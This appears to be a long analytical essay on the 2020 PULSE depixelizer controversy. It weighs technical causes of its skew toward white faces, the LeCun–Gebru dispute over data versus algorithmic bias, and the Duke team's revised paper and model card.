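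El Mhamdi's example also describes the older upsamplers better than it describes PULSE. If a Black face and a white face both shrink to the input exactly, both have a downscaling loss of zero, whether the loss squares the differences (L2) or not (L1), so switching from L2 to L1 would not favor either face. Only his general point still holds, which is that a formula with no reference to race can determine how much of a minority's appearance remains in the output.

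### Small skews that grow

Yoav Goldberg agreed with LeCun that biased data produce biased systems. He added that some systems are biased regardless of the data, and that creating a completely unbiased dataset is practically impossible. He also wrote that researchers had shown many times that systems amplify a small bias in their data.

A program can easily amplify a slight imbalance. If 51 of every 100 faces that fit an input are white and 49 are Black, a program that always returns the more probable kind will return a white face every time, even though someone who inspected only the dataset would have called it balanced.

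This makes Goldberg's remark about unbiased datasets more serious than it first appears. Balancing faces by seven race groups, two genders and five age bands requires 70 groups of equal size, even without accounting for lighting, hair or glasses. Small imbalances will remain, and a method that amplifies them will turn some into large ones.

It is less clear whether PULSE is such a method, since its random starts should preserve some of the minority's share. To show that it amplifies the imbalance, researchers would need to compare the rate of white faces among its outputs with the rate among the faces it could have returned. The people posting examples in June knew neither figure. In December, *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining* (2020) began to fill this gap by measuring how often PULSE changed a person's race or gender, or whether they wore glasses.

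### LeCun's fuller position

On 22 June LeCun explained his view in a thread of 17 tweets and a string of replies. He wrote that his claim was about this particular system, and that he would have said "*only* when data is biased" if he had meant that data were the only source of bias. He listed five sources of what he called societal bias in machine learning: the data, including how people collect and format them; the design of the features; the model's architecture; its objective function; and how people deploy it. The list includes El Mhamdi's loss functions and can accommodate Goldberg's objections.

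LeCun also distinguished this everyday bias from inductive bias, the assumptions that every learning method needs. Charles Isbell, a computer scientist, had professed to be confused by the discussion, saying that surely everyone knew learning algorithms had inductive biases beyond those in the data. LeCun replied that he had not been talking about inductive biases.

LeCun put data first because the technology had changed. Seven years earlier, he wrote, most systems relied on features that engineers had designed by hand, and these were a primary cause of bias. A program that looked for skin within a fixed range of colours, for example, would miss people outside that range no matter how many photographs its makers collected. Deep networks learn their own features from raw pixels, which removes many of those opportunities for error and leaves data as the main source. He added that choosing between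 logistic regression, a fully connected network and a convolutional network (three standard designs, from simple to specialised) would not make a system intrinsically biased towards certain types of people.

This position is stronger than his first tweet suggested. Nothing in the design of a convolutional network refers to skin, and with perfectly balanced data neither an L1 nor an L2 loss favours one group. But real data are uneven, and neutral assumptions then affect groups differently. In the two-tone population above, both rows of the table use the same data, and changing only the loss moves the answer from 0.735 to 0.8.

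Maxim Raginsky made the objection in general terms. He wrote that, in the emerging view of learning, results come from an interaction of architecture, data, training algorithm and loss function, and that researchers could not drop this view when discussing bias. He called LeCun's statement a bold assertion that needed proof, but neither LeCun nor his critics offered a measurement.

PULSE also fits the argument from learned features poorly. StyleGAN learned its features from photographs, but the Duke team designed the search by hand, including the sphere, the penalty that keeps the 18 lists together and the tolerance for a match. LeCun thought deep learning had made such human decisions less important. But he agreed with Soumith Chintala's comment that anyone who uses another group's trained model to extract features takes on that model's biases, and PULSE relies on StyleGAN in much the same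 way.

Isbell also worried that, if data were the main problem, the designer of an algorithm would have less reason to examine the assumptions in it, and the engineers who later used it would find it harder to understand the consequences. Two days later he granted that learned features might reduce the designer's bias. But he said that finding perfect data was then the only way left to give such a system knowledge about the world, and he asked whether that was an optimal "design choice".

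### Equalising the categories

On 21 June, LeCun wrote that the most efficient remedy was to equalise how often each category of sample appears during training, which forces the network to learn the features that matter for all of them. With 87% of people in one group and 13% in another, a developer could do this by showing each minority photograph about 6.7 times as often as each majority photograph, without collecting new ones.

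Alex Rubinsteyn answered that LeCun's proposal was also an algorithmic choice. He doubted that anyone could easily separate data from algorithm, because properties of the data and their social consequences ought to guide the choice of algorithm. His point is partly about terminology, since the proposal might well work whatever people call it. But it shows that "fix the data" can mean changing the training procedure while leaving the photographs as they are.

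Equal frequencies would solve only part of the problem for upsampling. In the two-tone population, equal weights give a mean of 0.55, a skin tone that nobody has. A program that returns sharp faces avoids such averages, but when the pixels fit both groups equally well, it will still give a person the wrong race half the time. Equalising the frequencies would stop those errors from falling mainly on the minority, which would be a real improvement, but it would not have guaranteed a Black face for the pixelated Obama.

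The Duke team could not apply the remedy directly either, because it had not trained any model itself. Damian told The Register that ideally there would have been a more balanced dataset and a pretrained model that reflected it. Someone would have had to retrain StyleGAN or change PULSE's search to compensate for StyleGAN's proportions.

On 23 June, Kareem Carr called the argument over data versus algorithms "dumb", writing that developers could adjust the algorithms to be less racially biased and adjust the data as well, and that both were solutions. This advice is hard to fault, but it doesn't show which change would have the larger effect on PULSE.

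### The people who made the choices

Ricardo Prada asked LeCun whether the bias might be largely in the researchers rather than their tools. He wrote that dozens of decisions between the idea and the publication could have produced a better result, but the researchers had never considered them important. Dirk Hovy, who had just published a study of bias in language systems, also called researchers' own design and thinking one of the more overlooked sources of bias.

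The Duke team's account largely supports Prada. Menon and Damian told The Register that they chose StyleGAN because its results were state of the art and CelebA because researchers commonly used it as a benchmark. Damian said that they would have spotted the problem if they had tested PULSE on more people of colour. All these choices followed the habits of the field, so Prada's phrase about bias "in the researchers" is a little misleading.

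David Ha, a research scientist at Google, argued that such habits could get into the algorithms themselves. As long as researchers measure progress on biased data, he said, those biases will also appear in the inductive biases of their systems. Synced quoted him as saying that it was "not helpful" to ask engineers simply to retrain with unbiased data. Suppose that a new method scores 0.1 points higher than the old one on white faces and 0.5 points lower on all others. On a benchmark that is 90% white, it raises the average by 0.04, so researchers adopt it. On an evenly divided benchmark, it would have lowered the average by 0.2. After several such rounds, the field's methods suit white faces better, and an engineer who retrains one of them on balanced data still keeps its design. If Ha is right, LeCun's "exact same system" might work less well in Senegal than LeCun assumed. The mechanism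 is plausible, but Ha offered no case in which it had affected a face generator.

Jolicoeur-Martineau, who had raised mode collapse, told Vice that data and method could both introduce bias but that it ultimately came from researchers. Jolicoeur-Martineau also said that the field needed more diversity, and that a team made up entirely of white men would probably not think about bias in its dataset or methods. PULSE does not illustrate this well, because Menon is Indian and the team's leader, Rudin, is a woman, yet they too missed the problem until the demo was public. More varied teams might catch more such faults on average, but a standard benchmark was enough to hide this one.

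Vidushi Marda wanted "a fundamental reconsideration of the institutions and individuals" that design, develop and deploy this technology in the first place. She wrote that her comment on the white faces was not a call for diverse datasets or better accuracy. No experiment on PULSE could confirm or refute her position, because she was not explaining the output. Her objection would still apply to a version of PULSE that got everyone's race right, and might even be stronger if police forces found that version more attractive. Her position and LeCun's diagnosis can both be correct, though they lead people to work on different things.

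### How much a few pictures can prove

The Obama output alone was enough to disprove the Duke team's claim that PULSE worked with any picture of a realistic face. Ness's runs and the later examples made it unlikely that this output was a fluke.

The pictures were much weaker evidence of how often this happened. If PULSE had ignored its inputs and generated faces of each race at StyleGAN's rates, five people of colour in a row would all have come out white about 20% of the time. The posted examples were also not a random sample. Nobody had a reason to tweet about a Black man who came out as a Black man, so successes went largely unseen. Klingemann, who had himself posted only a small set of faces, told The Verge that nobody could judge an algorithm from a few samples.

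People have since used this kind of caution as an excuse. Luu's *A discussion of discussions on AI bias* recounts a later case in which Playground AI's image tool turned an Asian student's face white when she asked for a professional profile photo. The company's chief executive responded by asking whether rolling a die once and getting a 1 would prove that the die was loaded. A single result would not prove that, but the tool can be tested repeatedly. Luu did this with his own photographs and found that the tool usually turned his Vietnamese face white when he used a pale winter picture, and South Asian or African when he used a tanned summer one. Ness had run a similar but smaller test in 2020, within a day of the Obama post.

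More runs would still have needed care, because PULSE is sensitive to things other than race. The blog AI Weirdness (2020) tried it on film characters on 26 June. For the Star Wars villain Kylo Ren, PULSE put eyes where his cheekbones had been and an upper lip in place of his chin, and a tighter crop helped only somewhat. A plush giraffe became a man with orange skin and glowing blue eyes. Under the Duke instructions, users were to align each face before shrinking it, and a user who skipped that step could get a different person's face for reasons unrelated to skin colour. A fair test would use the same crop and lighting for everyone.

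Failed searches also make the early pictures harder to interpret, and the cutoff Damian added on 20 June did not fully solve the problem. In Gitee's copy of the code, the program checks the lowest error reached at any step against the cutoff but returns the face from the last step, which may be a worse match. Failed searches can be common. *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs* (2023) reports that PULSE gave no output for 7,908 of 30,000 celebrity portraits shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, even with twice the default number of steps.

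A careful count of PULSE's outputs would have measured the skew toward white faces without identifying its cause. The outputs would include too many white faces if the training photographs did, if the generator had failed to learn some kinds of faces, or if the search missed faces the generator could produce. To tell these causes apart, researchers had to change one part at a time, by running the same search on a generator trained on different faces or a different search on the same StyleGAN generator.

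## How the argument turned to conduct, 21 to 28 June 2020

Little of the argument over PULSE was between LeCun and Gebru themselves. Gebru objected to LeCun's explanation on 21 June. He answered at length on 22 June, and she withdrew from the discussion. On 25 June they exchanged messages about an apology. Other people continued the argument between these exchanges, and much of it was about whether LeCun had answered Gebru properly.

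### The exchange, day by day

In a post on 21 June, which The Register reproduced, Gebru wrote, "I'm sick of this framing. Tired of it." She said that many scholars had tried to explain, and that "you can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias". In another post she suggested that LeCun watch the tutorial she and Denton had just given at CVPR. "For once listen to us people from marginalized communities," she wrote, adding that if he would not listen during worldwide protests, she was not sure when he would. She also reminded him that Ruha Benjamin had spoken at ICLR, "your house, your conference".

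She complained that LeCun's account of harm was too narrow, and that people like her had repeatedly said so but the field's leaders had not listened.

Later on 21 June LeCun wrote that engineers needed to be more careful about bias than researchers, because it does more damage in a product than in a paper. According to Synced, Gebru replied "Again. UNBELIEVABLE." and asked what it would take, given that experts had already brought him their books, talks and tutorials.

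LeCun posted a thread of 17 tweets on Monday 22 June. He began by denying that he had reduced harms to dataset bias, then listed the sources of bias. In a postscript he wrote that "people like us" should discuss the substance of these questions "in a non-emotional and rational manner". His last tweet asked people to avoid "assuming bad intent from your interlocutor". He said such assumptions inflamed emotions, hurt people who could be helpful and delayed solutions.

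Gebru answered that LeCun's colleagues might or might not try to educate him. "But I have better things to do than this," she wrote. LeCun replied that he was sad she was "not willing to discuss the substance" and that he had hoped to learn something. He mentioned that several groups at Facebook worked entirely on fairness, bias and the social impact of AI.

Critics attacked the thread over the next two days, and on 24 June an anonymous user defended LeCun. "But this isn't how reasoned debate works!" the user wrote, worrying that the social justice movement's norms of argument were eroding people's ability to debate ideas. According to VentureBeat, LeCun championed these opinions in a Facebook post on 25 June.

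Later that day he wrote to Gebru that he very much admired her work and was sorry "that the way I communicated here became the story". He said he wished she would talk with him and others at Facebook about fighting bias together. (The Gradient dates this post to 26 June, probably because of time zones.) Gebru compared the message to being told "I'm sorry that's how it made you feel", which she said did not own up to the actual thing. She wrote that how he communicated had become the story because it was "a pattern of marginalization".

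Her objection to the wording is fair. LeCun regretted that people were talking about his manner but did not say that anything was wrong with it, and only hours earlier he had promoted a post that treated his critics as a danger to debate. Still, he praised her work and offered to cooperate, which he had not done in the thread.

Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's vice-president of AI, apologised to Gebru the same day. VentureBeat reported that he was sorry for how the conversation had escalated and said it was important to listen to people who had experienced racial injustice. He promised that Facebook AI would embrace change and education but gave no specifics. The company was days away from an advertising boycott over hateful content, which Verizon joined that Thursday. This gave Facebook a commercial reason to calm the dispute, but it doesn't show that Pesenti was insincere.

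LeCun left Twitter on Sunday 28 June. In his farewell he asked everyone to "please stop attacking each other via Twitter or other means", and in particular to stop attacking Gebru and his other critics.

LeCun had returned to Twitter by March 2021. The Next Web's *Facebook AI boss Yann LeCun goes off in Twitter rant* describes a "tirade" that began when he announced new Facebook research on fairness.

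### "When" and "only when"

In his first sentence, LeCun had written that machine-learning systems "are biased when data is biased". Taken literally, this means that biased data always makes a system biased, but not that biased data is the only cause, so LeCun was right that he had not written "only when".

But people often hear such sentences as if the "only" were there. A parent who tells a child "you can have dessert when you've finished your peas" means that otherwise there will be no dessert. Linguists call this "conditional perfection". Listeners assume that the condition a speaker mentions is the only one that matters.

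The rest of the tweet encouraged that reading. LeCun stressed that the "*exact* same system" would make everyone look African if it were trained on photographs from Senegal, which suggests that the rest of the system hardly matters. He had also made the point before. Catherine Stinson, the philosopher who wrote *Fuck the Algorithm*, says a popular view among AI researchers is that the blame belongs with either people or data, "but preferably data". Anyone who had often heard this view would reasonably take the tweet as another instance of it.

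Taken literally, LeCun's sentence is false if his own remedy works, because equalising the categories during training can then produce a fair system from a skewed set of photographs. LeCun could answer that the rebalanced data are no longer biased. More likely, he meant the sentence as a loose remark about the usual cause of bias, and readers use context to fill in what such remarks leave out.

VentureBeat conceded that LeCun might have left out other causes for brevity. This is plausible, because his post was about 275 characters long and Twitter's limit was 280. But the second and third sentences of the post already made the claim he later said he had meant, that PULSE's bias came from its data, so he could have left out the first sentence.

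One reader of Synced accused him of making a general claim and then retreating to the part about the Duke model. That is a little unfair, since the original post contained both claims, but he did defend the specific one more firmly in the thread.

Gebru's reading was therefore reasonable on 21 June. It was harder to defend after LeCun explicitly rejected it on 22 June, but it lasted. *The Batch*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, later attributed to LeCun the "only when" claim he had disowned. Its summary in *Representing the Underrepresented* was that he thought models aren't biased until they learn from biased data.

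### "People like us"

VentureBeat's article was an opinion column by Khari Johnson, who firmly supported Gebru. Johnson reported that LeCun had finished by suggesting that Gebru avoid getting emotional, and that many women in AI had interpreted the comment as sexist. The philosopher Shannon Vallor wrote that LeCun had ended by telling "a Black woman scholar, to fix her tone and control her emotions". Johnson and Vallor were interpreting LeCun's postscript, which did not mention Gebru by name and used the phrase "people like us", which included LeCun himself.

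It was still natural to think that he meant Gebru. He posted the thread as a reply to her, just after she had written that she was sick and tired of his framing. Because his own posts had been calm, a general appeal for calm seemed directed at her. His appeal not to assume bad intent fits her posts less well. She had accused people of assuming that they were experts in everything and of refusing to listen, which is a charge of arrogance more than of malice.

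Johnson also paraphrased the anonymous post that LeCun had endorsed in stronger terms. The user was worried that certain norms "are eroding" people's ability to engage in constructive discourse. In Johnson's paraphrase, social justice movements "will take away" that ability. Both paraphrases made LeCun look harsher than the original words did.

Nicolas Le Roux, a researcher at Google, told LeCun that asking people not to be emotional was tone policing, which means responding to the tone of a complaint instead of its content. He wrote that this was known to maintain the balance of power and was linked to stereotypes about Black women.

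Most of the thread does not fit that description, because LeCun wrote mainly about the causes of bias and turned to manners only at the end. The charge is stronger for Gebru's second complaint, that people from marginalised groups kept explaining this and nobody heard them. LeCun did not answer that complaint in the thread, and his closing advice was about how to conduct a discussion. Victor Zimmermann complained that people had asked LeCun to listen, and he had gone on to "explain the issue back at them".

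One reason a request for calm can bother people is that it may burden some more than others. The Gradient cites a study, *Can an Angry Woman Get Ahead?*, which concluded that anger brought men rewards but made women seem incompetent and unworthy of power. Gebru had made a similar complaint in a 2019 document, in which she and three others alleged that senior managers at Google dismissed observations about inequality as "temper tantrums" (Simonite, 2021, *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*).

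Simonite also reports a complaint about Gebru's manner from the same summer as the PULSE quarrel. A colleague had praised a new text generator on an internal mailing list, and Gebru replied with a warning that such systems sometimes produced racist and sexist language. When others carried on without mentioning her comment, she called them out for ignoring her, and a heated argument followed. One Google researcher told Simonite that Gebru's behaviour was "very far outside the norm" and made some people avoid her or certain technical topics. Gebru agreed that the dispute became heated but said it was productive because it forced attention to the experiences of women at the company.

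Gebru and LeCun may both be right. Gebru's colleagues overlooked her warning when she first gave it and noticed once she was angry. But a warning also reaches fewer people if some of them stay away to avoid a fight. LeCun's advice about emotion was therefore reasonable as a general point about persuasion, but he chose a bad place for it, at the end of a reply to someone who had just complained that nobody listened to her.

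### Who should have listened to whom

Devin Guillory, a doctoral student at Berkeley, objected that LeCun had given "a tweetorial to an expert in this field" without refuting any of Gebru's points or asking her to clarify them. Vallor noted that LeCun's 17 tweets included no questions for her. Others called the tweets mansplaining.

LeCun replied that the thread was "obviously not just for Timnit" but also for readers who knew far less about these issues than she did. He added that he learned things about his own specialities from students and postdocs. Ana Marasović answered that this was not obvious at all, because he had posted his explanations in reply to a tweet with the words "listen to us" without crediting the people the tweet referred to.

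LeCun's explanation of unbalanced data could help newcomers following the exchange, but it told Gebru nothing she didn't know. He could have satisfied both audiences by adding a sentence acknowledging her work. The one project he later mentioned having cited came from Facebook's own laboratory. Johnson wrote that LeCun did not appear to engage with Gebru's research at any point that week. In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, the sociologist Mike Zajko traces much of the anger to this lack of acknowledgement. A leading figure had repeated a familiar claim as if nobody had gone beyond it, and the criticism was fiercer because similar arguments had happened many times before. On 23 June, Rachel Thomas, another critic, posted a link for people asking what was missing from LeCun's "very narrow framing of bias".

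This is the best supported of the charges against LeCun, but it does not show that he was wrong about PULSE. Gebru had studied the harms of machine learning for years, which gave him good reason to read her work before generalising about those harms. Why a search through StyleGAN returned a white face was a different question. His knowledge of neural networks was also relevant to it, and answering it required measurements more than deference to either of them.

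Some of LeCun's defenders also appealed to authority. One wrote that if anyone was an expert in bias in machine learning, it was the "Turing Award winner". But LeCun had won the award for his work on neural networks, and he had acknowledged Gebru's knowledge of these issues.

Gebru had asked people to listen to scholars and to people from marginalised communities. These are separate grounds for deference, and Tao and Varshney (2021) concentrate on the second in *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society*. They draw on the sociologist Robert Merton, who examined the idea that members of a group have special access to knowledge about it. The strong version holds that only members can have this knowledge, and the weaker one that they have an advantage. Tao and Varshney place Gebru's posts near the strong end. They describe her as an insider to the experience of discrimination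 and an outsider in a field with few Black women, and LeCun as the reverse.

Tao and Varshney also estimated the gender and race of machine-learning researchers from the names on their papers. Among researchers whose names suggested that they were Black, the average estimated probability of being male was 0.83 for those who published nothing in the "computers and society" category and 0.72 for those who published only there. For names that suggested white researchers, the figures were 0.82 and 0.74. Tao and Varshney acknowledge that names are a crude guide. But if the pattern is real, discounting the field's work on society means discounting work that women are more likely to do.

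Experience of discrimination can help a researcher find a problem. According to Simonite, Joy Buolamwini had noticed that some face detectors worked less well on Black people before she and Gebru published their audit. But experience could not show whether PULSE's skew came from FFHQ, StyleGAN or the search. Merton himself argued for combining the knowledge of insiders and outsiders. Tao and Varshney also have less support for their claim that LeCun's perspective excluded lived experience from valid knowledge. He had ignored Gebru's appeal to it, but he had not argued that it was worthless.

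### Good faith and the crowd

LeCun's supporters said that people were mischaracterising him and that he was plainly arguing in good faith. Le Roux did not dispute his good faith. "Yann, I know you mean well," he wrote, adding that he had seen many well-meaning people become defensive in the same way before they stopped to listen. He was criticising the effect of LeCun's reply, so defending LeCun's intentions did not answer the criticism.

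Other critics did question LeCun's motives. Vallor told him he was "far too smart not to know what that means", and Jonathan Peck wrote that LeCun clearly hadn't hoped to learn anything. Guillory, quoted in VentureBeat, accused him of "gaslighting Black women and dismissing tons of scholarly work". Gaslighting means manipulating people until they doubt their own sanity, and nothing in LeCun's posts shows him trying to do that. His defenders had a good case against accusations of this kind.

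They also had a reasonable objection to Le Roux's main advice, which was to resist the urge to defend or explain oneself when given feedback, "even when the criticism is unfounded". The anonymous user called this kind of argument a threat to debate. The advice seems sensible for the first few minutes, because people who start by defending themselves often stop listening. But someone who always followed it could never correct a misreading, and LeCun was entitled to answer the factual question of whether he had said "only".

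One supporter told LeCun that "the popular mob" had chosen him and that all he could do now was apologise for something he hadn't done. Synced reported thousands of likes, comments and retweets, and complained that far too many people were just attacking either LeCun or Gebru. Some comments beneath Synced's article were hostile too. One reader called Gebru rude and said she had not learned how to argue for her position, and someone replied that racism was the only possible reason for thinking so. Another reader called LeCun a Marxist agitator and wanted him deported to Venezuela. Gebru told Simonite that, during the mailing-list dispute that summer, a man had messaged her privately to say he wasn't surprised she got harassed online.

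Debate was still possible at first, despite the crowd. Between 22 and 24 June, Isbell, Raginsky and other researchers put technical objections to LeCun, and he answered several of them. But the reaction to his manner made each further post harder for him, and by the end of the week he had stopped posting.

Nine months later, the blog post *The Fight for Ethics in AI's Lossy Compression Problem* (2021) said LeCun had been "temporarily hounded off Twitter" by Gebru, who it said appeared to be leading a pile-on. The order of events fits this account poorly. Gebru said she was leaving the discussion on 22 June, six days before he left Twitter, and her reply on 25 June answered a message he had sent her. Her first posts drew a great deal of attention to him, but that is different from directing what strangers wrote afterwards.

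### Kurenkov's lessons on debate

Andrey Kurenkov, a Stanford doctoral student and an editor of The Gradient, collected many of these posts in an essay and drew lessons from them. He belonged to the community that was arguing, and he thought LeCun's response to Gebru deserved the scrutiny it received, though he made no claims about LeCun's intentions.

One of his lessons is that people should be able to discuss complicated topics rationally and disagree with respect. When the critic is an expert, he wrote, this means addressing her points instead of criticising her emotion, and not needlessly explaining the topic to her. Another is that people should word their claims carefully, especially leaders whose statements many will read. Charles Sutton, who had known LeCun for more than a decade, had given him much the same advice on 21 June, writing that he must speak about these issues but "MUST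 speak more carefully than this".

Kurenkov suggested that LeCun could have replied better by saying he hadn't meant to suggest that data were the only factor and thanking Gebru for pointing it out. LeCun's thread opened with the same denial, so the suggestion changes his manner much more than his content. A defender of LeCun could object that Kurenkov was policing his tone. Kurenkov held LeCun to a higher standard because of his stature, since others might copy the way he communicated. That is a fair reason, but it implies that powerful people should be more careful with their tone, so tone is no longer irrelevant.

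Following the lesson on respect also requires more of the person responding than of the critic. Kurenkov acknowledged that LeCun's first tweet could be read in more than one way, and Gebru had answered the worst reading without asking which he meant. He attributed her exasperation to experts like her constantly having to correct the same misconception. That makes her reaction understandable, but it does not make her reading correct. As for careful wording, leaders who see how a hasty tweet is received may decide to say nothing, which Sutton did not want.

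### Harms that better data would not fix

LeCun responded to Gebru's comments about harms by discussing bias. In a single tweet, he quoted her phrase about reducing harms to dataset bias, then explained that he had never said systems were biased only when data were. He included deployment in his list of causes, but the two never discussed what harm a tool like PULSE might do, or to whom.

Colleagues' questions about the exchange prompted a letter in *The Batch*, *How “Unbiased” AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*, which describes a hypothetical system for lenders built on unbiased data. If the loans trap borrowers in debt and most borrowers are poor, a system that treats every applicant alike could help lenders do more damage to poor borrowers.

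Stinson gives a real case that involved no training data. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order and ran short of teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. In US census data, 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. The list of names was accurate, and Stinson points out that correcting "the data" would have meant changing the children's surnames. To avoid the delay, the boards would have had to change the rule or hire teachers sooner.

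On 23 June, Kareem Carr wrote that people who hear that a culture they care about is racist often move to a more comfortable conversation about technical details. He suspected that this was happening in the argument over PULSE. Zajko similarly argues that blaming data can deflect responsibility by locating the problem outside AI. Carr's suspicion is difficult to disprove because any technical answer would seem to confirm it. But the cause of PULSE's white faces was a real technical question. Zajko's argument is stronger because it does not depend on what LeCun was thinking.

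Stinson treats the source of a bias and the responsibility for it as separate questions. She borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between recklessness, which is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence, which is being unaware of a risk one should have known about. Even if LeCun was right that the bias came from the photographs, that would not settle whether Nvidia or the Duke team should have noticed it before the public did.

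## The authors' revision and what researchers and critics owe each other, June and July 2020

Menon and colleagues at Duke answered their critics in the same week that LeCun wrote his thread, in a note at the top of their GitHub page that The Verge quoted on 23 June. They first responded to a common worry that someone would use PULSE to identify a person in a blurred photograph. They said this was "impossible", because the program makes faces of people who do not exist. They then acknowledged the skew towards white faces and promised to discuss it in their paper.

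In a later version of the note, Menon and colleagues replaced their explanation of the bias with a pointer to the finished section and a model card. They also deleted from the instructions their claim that PULSE worked with any picture of a realistic face. Malimonov's page for the public demo, *Face-Depixelizer* (tg-bomze, 2020), reproduces the newer note, but a copy of the Duke code that another user made between the two versions still includes the deleted claim.

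The team said much the same to the press. In an email to Vice, they said that the Flickr photographs used to train StyleGAN were more diverse than CelebA but had their own biases, which StyleGAN inherited. Menon and Damian told The Register that they didn't want to "point fingers at anyone", because implicit biases were systemic. They also said that they hadn't initially been thinking about such problems, which makes their answer sound less like an excuse. Nvidia had not replied to their message about StyleGAN. A company spokesperson told The Register that Nvidia was always striving for better datasets and algorithms, but gave no details.

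The revised paper added a section on racial bias and a model card, neither of which was in the March preprint. The Register mentioned the new section in the week after the conference, and on 30 June Synced (2020) quoted from it and noted the card. The revision was first available through a Google Drive link in the GitHub note. The team posted it as the third version of their preprint on 20 July.

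### Four possible causes

In the new section, the team considered four possible sources of the bias: the sphere that confines the search, searches that fail to find a match, the optimiser that moves from one face to the next, and StyleGAN itself.

The sphere could affect the bias if faces of people of colour lay in sparsely populated parts of StyleGAN's latent space. PULSE searches only at the distance from the centre where nearly all random lists of numbers fall, so it would miss faces that lay mostly closer in or further out. The team ran PULSE with spheres of different radii and saw no effect on the bias.

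This makes one kind of exclusion less likely. But a group can also be rare because it occupies a small patch of the sphere, and if the patch is equally small at every radius, changing the radius won't reveal it. The team also didn't name its other constraint, the geodesic cross loss, as a possible cause. That penalty keeps StyleGAN's 18 lists similar to one another, and a strict penalty might rule out some people's faces more than others'.

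Failed searches were a plausible cause of the white faces because the first public code had returned its best attempt even when nothing matched. If StyleGAN could generate few faces that matched a pixelated photo of a Black person, the search might have failed and returned a white face by default. The team tested this on a new set of photographs.

### What the FairFace percentages measured

FairFace is a face dataset with roughly equal numbers in seven labelled race groups. The team took 100 photographs from each group, shrank them by a factor of 64 and ran PULSE five times on each. They then recorded how often it found a face that matched the small image:

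| Group | Runs that found a matching face |
|---|---|
| Black | 79.2% |
| White | 83.4% |
| East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian, Middle Eastern | between the rates for white and Latino/Hispanic faces |
| Latino/Hispanic | 90.2% |

The percentages are shares of runs, so the figure for Black faces means that 396 of 500 runs succeeded. As in the original tests, a run counted as a success if it produced a matching face of any race, so PULSE could have produced white faces for all 100 Black people and still scored 100%.

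White faces had the second-lowest rate, which would make no sense if the table measured how well PULSE preserved race, because nobody in June had complained that it changed the race of white people.

The table does support the team's narrower conclusion that failure to converge was not the main cause. Even if every failed search had returned a white face under the old code, this could have whitened at most 20.8% of the outputs for Black faces.

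The 4.2-point gap between Black and white faces may be due to chance. If all 500 runs in each group were independent, its standard error would be about 2.5 points. The five runs on each photograph probably tend to succeed or fail together, and if they always did, the standard error would be about 5.5 points. The 11-point gap between Black and Latino/Hispanic faces is harder to attribute to chance, though it is the widest of 21 possible comparisons. The team warned in the model card that the samples were small.

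PULSE had never failed on its original test set, CelebA HQ, whose faces were almost 90% white, yet it failed on 16.6% of its runs with FairFace's white faces. Race can't explain that difference, so CelebA HQ must have been easier in other ways, perhaps in pose, lighting or hairstyle, which the team named in the model card as factors that might affect the results.

The team acknowledged in the card that its measure ignored the diversity of the faces PULSE found over many runs, "an important measure that was difficult to quantify". A rough count of race would have been easier than measuring diversity in general. The runs had produced about 3,000 matching faces, and one person spending ten seconds on each could have sorted them into broad groups in a little over eight hours. The labels would have been crude, especially for people who don't exist, but they would have addressed the complaint about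 the Obama picture, which the published percentages did not.

Readers could easily miss the distinction. On 1 July, *Image Resolution in Black and White* (2020), an item in *The Batch*, reported that the Duke team had blamed unbalanced training data. According to the item, when the team trained its system on a more diverse dataset, "its accuracy with respect to race ranged from ...".

Almost all of that is wrong. The team had not retrained any model, the diverse photographs were for testing, and the percentages measured how often PULSE found any match. A reader of the newsletter would have concluded that better data had largely fixed PULSE and proved LeCun right, when nobody had yet tried his remedy.

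### Restarts that made no difference

The team's third possible explanation was that the permitted part of StyleGAN's latent space held plenty of matching faces of people of colour, but the optimiser kept missing them. If so, they reasoned, searching from enough random starting points should find some. They tried this and again saw no effect, though they published neither the number of starts nor a count of the results by race.

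Klingemann had reported the opposite in June, after restarting his own search on the pixelated Obama. The Duke team replied that more diverse images did seem to exist in the enlarged latent space, where StyleGAN's 18 lists can vary freely. But other researchers had found a cat in that space, so StyleGAN might not normally generate a face found there.

This is a good answer to anyone who took Klingemann's pictures as proof that StyleGAN was unbiased, but it is weaker as a defence of PULSE. A space that contains cats can also contain realistic Black faces, and PULSE already searches a slightly enlarged space. The team had to decide how far to enlarge it. A looser limit might have allowed more faces of colour but also more distorted ones, and the team reported no test of that trade-off.

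The null result is also weaker evidence about the optimiser than the team suggested. Restarting the search helps only if the problem is a bad starting point, because it changes where the search begins but not how it moves. If the optimiser tends to darken the lighting on a white face instead of changing the face, it will do so from every starting point.

The result is surprising in one respect. Joni Salminen and colleagues had classified about a tenth of StyleGAN's faces as Black. If PULSE's starting faces were similar, 50 random starts would include at least one Black face more than 99% of the time. Those starts should often have led to Black faces for an input like Obama's, unless StyleGAN's Black faces matched his pixels poorly or the search moved away from them. It is unclear from the team's report which of these happened, or whether a few Black faces appeared and the team meant only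 that white ones dominated.

The remaining possible source of the bias was StyleGAN. The team cited Salminen's figures and wrote that the generator's bias would extend to anything built on it. They added that mode collapse might have worsened the bias already in the training photographs. This was more careful than their first GitHub note, which had pointed to the dataset, because a generator's bias could come from its photographs, its training or both.

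However, they had reached this conclusion mostly by ruling out other causes, and they published no numbers for the experiments behind two of the three they ruled out. None of their tests changed the generator while keeping the search the same. StyleGAN was a reasonable first explanation to consider in July 2020, but the revision did not show how much of the skew it caused.

### The card and its "art project"

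The model card followed the format that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed. Andrey Kurenkov, in The Gradient, called the team's response "well done" and pointed out that the card's caveats closely resembled those in the Mitchell paper's sample card for a smile detector.

The team copied a caveat from the smile detector's model card that the evaluation "does not capture race or skin type". This was true of the smile detector, but PULSE's own table sorted the results by race. A more useful caveat would have been that the table recorded the race of the people in the inputs, not of the generated faces.

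The team also wrote that it lacked the computing power to analyse combinations such as race and gender. At PULSE's published speed of about five seconds per search, the entire FairFace test of 3,500 runs would have taken just under five hours on one graphics processor. Doubling the test to give each race group 100 men and 100 women would have taken less than ten hours. Perhaps the two lead authors, who had just graduated, no longer had access to the same machines. But FairFace also includes gender labels, so the team could have split its existing results by gender without running more searches, though with smaller samples.

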